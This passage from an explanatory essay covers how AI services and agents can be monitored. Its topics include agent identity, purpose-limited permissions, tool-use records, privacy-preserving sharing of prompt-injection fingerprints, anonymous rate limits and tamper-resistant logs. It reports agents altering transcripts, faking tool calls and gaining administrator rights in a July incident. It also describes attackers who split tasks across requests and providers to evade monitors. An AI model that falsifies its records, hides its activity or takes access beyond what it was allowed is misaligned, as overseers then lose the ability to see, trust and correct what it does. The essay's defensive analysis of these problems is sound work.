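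Identifying the agent instead of the person doesn't solve this. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that a developer can very easily copy, modify or restart an agent, and so escape a penalty attached to the old version. An agent's identity therefore has to lead back to a person or company. The legal proposal *How to Count AIs* (2026) would require agents that take economically significant actions to belong to a registered legal entity. The other party to a deal would see that entity's credential, and investigators could obtain the name of the human behind it. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the infrastructure still missing.

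People can lose access if a provider won't accept their documents. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* describes a user who lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, and lost his account right after verifying his identity with a Russian passport, though the reason was unclear. Identity checks also attach names to conversations about health, money or politics, which makes a leak more harmful.

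#### Permission for a purpose

A service can ask what a user needs an answer for and release only what that purpose requires. The wholesaler could let its accountants get pay totals for whole departments, but never for two groups that differ by one person. This helps because a coalition then needs members whose permissions together cover all the pieces, though it doesn't reveal who shares answers.

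Companies already do something similar internally. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between one company's staff and several AI vendors. Every request can be traced to a person or a registered application, and the gateway applies the company's policies to it. Staff never hold a vendor's key. For an application's requests, the gateway can use a short-lived credential valid only for that application.

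Verifying a user's purpose is harder outside a company. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) explains that international rules require banks to identify their customers and understand the purpose of the business relationship. A public AI service often has only the user's word, and GTG-1002 falsely claimed to be doing defensive security tests.

The checks also take time, and users may have to disclose confidential plans. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes stricter checks for uses with more serious consequences, so that low-risk uses need little proof. It also warns against trusting people because they are well documented. Documents make an identity harder to fake and the person easier to find later, but they are not evidence of good intentions.

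Like an index of past sessions, permissions work only if somebody already knows which answers are dangerous together.

#### Records of tool use

If agents run on the service's own platform, their tool calls can show where the answers go. For example, if the caller has an agent put both pay totals in one spreadsheet, the record of that step distinguishes the two worlds, because nobody combines the totals in the second. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such records, if trustworthy, are new evidence that their theorem does not cover.

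Tool records cover only what happens on the platform, so a caller who subtracts the totals on paper, or with a program on a private computer, leaves none. These records are also more intrusive than a list of questions, since they can contain whole files, commands and passwords.

OpenAI already monitors the tool use of its most capable models during training and testing. Doing the same for customers is harder because many of them run tools on their own machines and would have to send the records to the provider. The provider would then have to trust customers to report honestly, unless a separate system produced the records.

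#### Sharing between providers

An attacker can send each piece of a task to a different AI company. Each company then has only part of the evidence, however well it monitors its own users. If the companies combined the requests they received, a single monitor could find all the pieces. But it still couldn't tell the two earlier worlds apart unless the companies also compared identities or had evidence of what happened to the answers.

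Evidence of the outcome can be very useful. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the agents to the breach by comparing a few credentials, without exchanging all their logs.

Routine sharing of requests would be much more intrusive. A person who trusts one company with a medical question may not want its competitors to have it. *BinaryShield* (2025) therefore describes a way for services to share fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the text:

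1. When a service detects a likely attempt to plant instructions for a model, it removes personal details from the prompt.
2. A program turns the prompt into a list of zeros and ones that represents its content.
3. The service flips some of these bits at random before sharing the list.
4. Another service compares the list with its own fingerprints by counting the positions where they differ.

The random flips give the service some deniability about each bit. In the standard form of this technique, the chance of a flip is 1/(1 + *e*^α), where a smaller α means more privacy. With α = 3, the service flips about 4.7% of the bits. A match is still easy to recognise, because two services' lists for the same prompt differ in about 9% of positions, while lists for unrelated prompts differ in about half.

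This works against an attacker who sends the same prompt to many services. It is much less useful against a task split into different requests, because their fingerprints needn't resemble one another. As of late 2026, no AI provider appears to have announced that it routinely exchanges users' requests with competitors. Providers do publish individual cases, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

### Linking requests without names

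Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring how a company trains a model. Several recent designs try to limit abuse without letting the service track each user.

A service that limits the number of requests normally identifies its users, which also lets it link everything they ask. *STAR* (2026) enforces the limit anonymously with trusted hardware, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the computer's operator. One intended use is AI services that answer sensitive questions, such as those about health.

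An anonymous limit on requests prevents floods and can make repeated attempts harder, but it does little to stop a task split into a few requests. If each person may send 100 requests a day, a task split into five requests fits easily within the limit, and the privacy guarantee keeps the service from determining that the same person sent all five.

A credential could instead give each person one permanent pseudonym per provider. The provider could then link a person's requests without learning their name, and two providers couldn't match their users by pseudonym. The European Union adopted technical rules for digital identity wallets in November 2024, and a European Commission discussion paper addressed pseudonyms for these wallets a year later. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a proposal in which a person vouches for every program that uses a website, cites both documents. Such a pseudonym would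 be more useful for monitoring than an anonymous limit, but it still wouldn't expose two people who share answers.

A long series of linked questions can reveal who is asking, even under a pseudonym. *πCreds* (2026) notes that language models are good at identifying who wrote anonymous text. As future work, it suggests running them inside trusted hardware to detect when one person holds several identities, without showing anyone the underlying data.

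A whole monitor could run inside such hardware, read the linked requests and release only its alarms. Fewer people could then read the requests, but the monitor would have no more evidence than before. Privacy would also depend on how often it raised false alarms, because a person who checks one reads an innocent client's private conversations.

### Records that agents can alter

The two-worlds proof assumes the monitor has a complete and accurate record, which real monitors often lack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated in some places. Once an agent can change its own record, the monitor must also distinguish a world in which the agent did nothing from one in which it acted and erased the evidence.

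Storing records where the agent can't reach them reduces this problem. Some agents in the July incident realised that they could edit the logs inside their containers, the closed environments in which they ran, but correctly concluded that those logs were not the authoritative record. The investigators later read transcripts that were stored elsewhere, and found no case in which an agent had successfully edited one after the event.

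Storing the log safely isn't enough if an agent can falsify what goes into it, as some did in July by faking tool calls. The wholesaler should therefore take its records from the system that carries out the action. For example, the bank's record of a payment is better evidence than the agent's account of it, and the record of a database going offline should come from the database itself.

Comparing two separate records can also reveal gaps in either one. In July, the system sometimes reset an agent's container to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of its transcript but not the messages it had posted to the shared board. The investigators tried to match a sample of messages to the actions that had posted them, and from this they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could not have made this estimate from the transcripts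 alone, because an agent whose record is missing looks the same as an agent that was idle.

The board was not fully protected either. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights over the machines that ran the repository, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the following day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages significantly, but they can't rule it out. If OpenAI had copied the board every few minutes to a machine that no agent could reach, comparing the copies would have revealed later changes to old messages.
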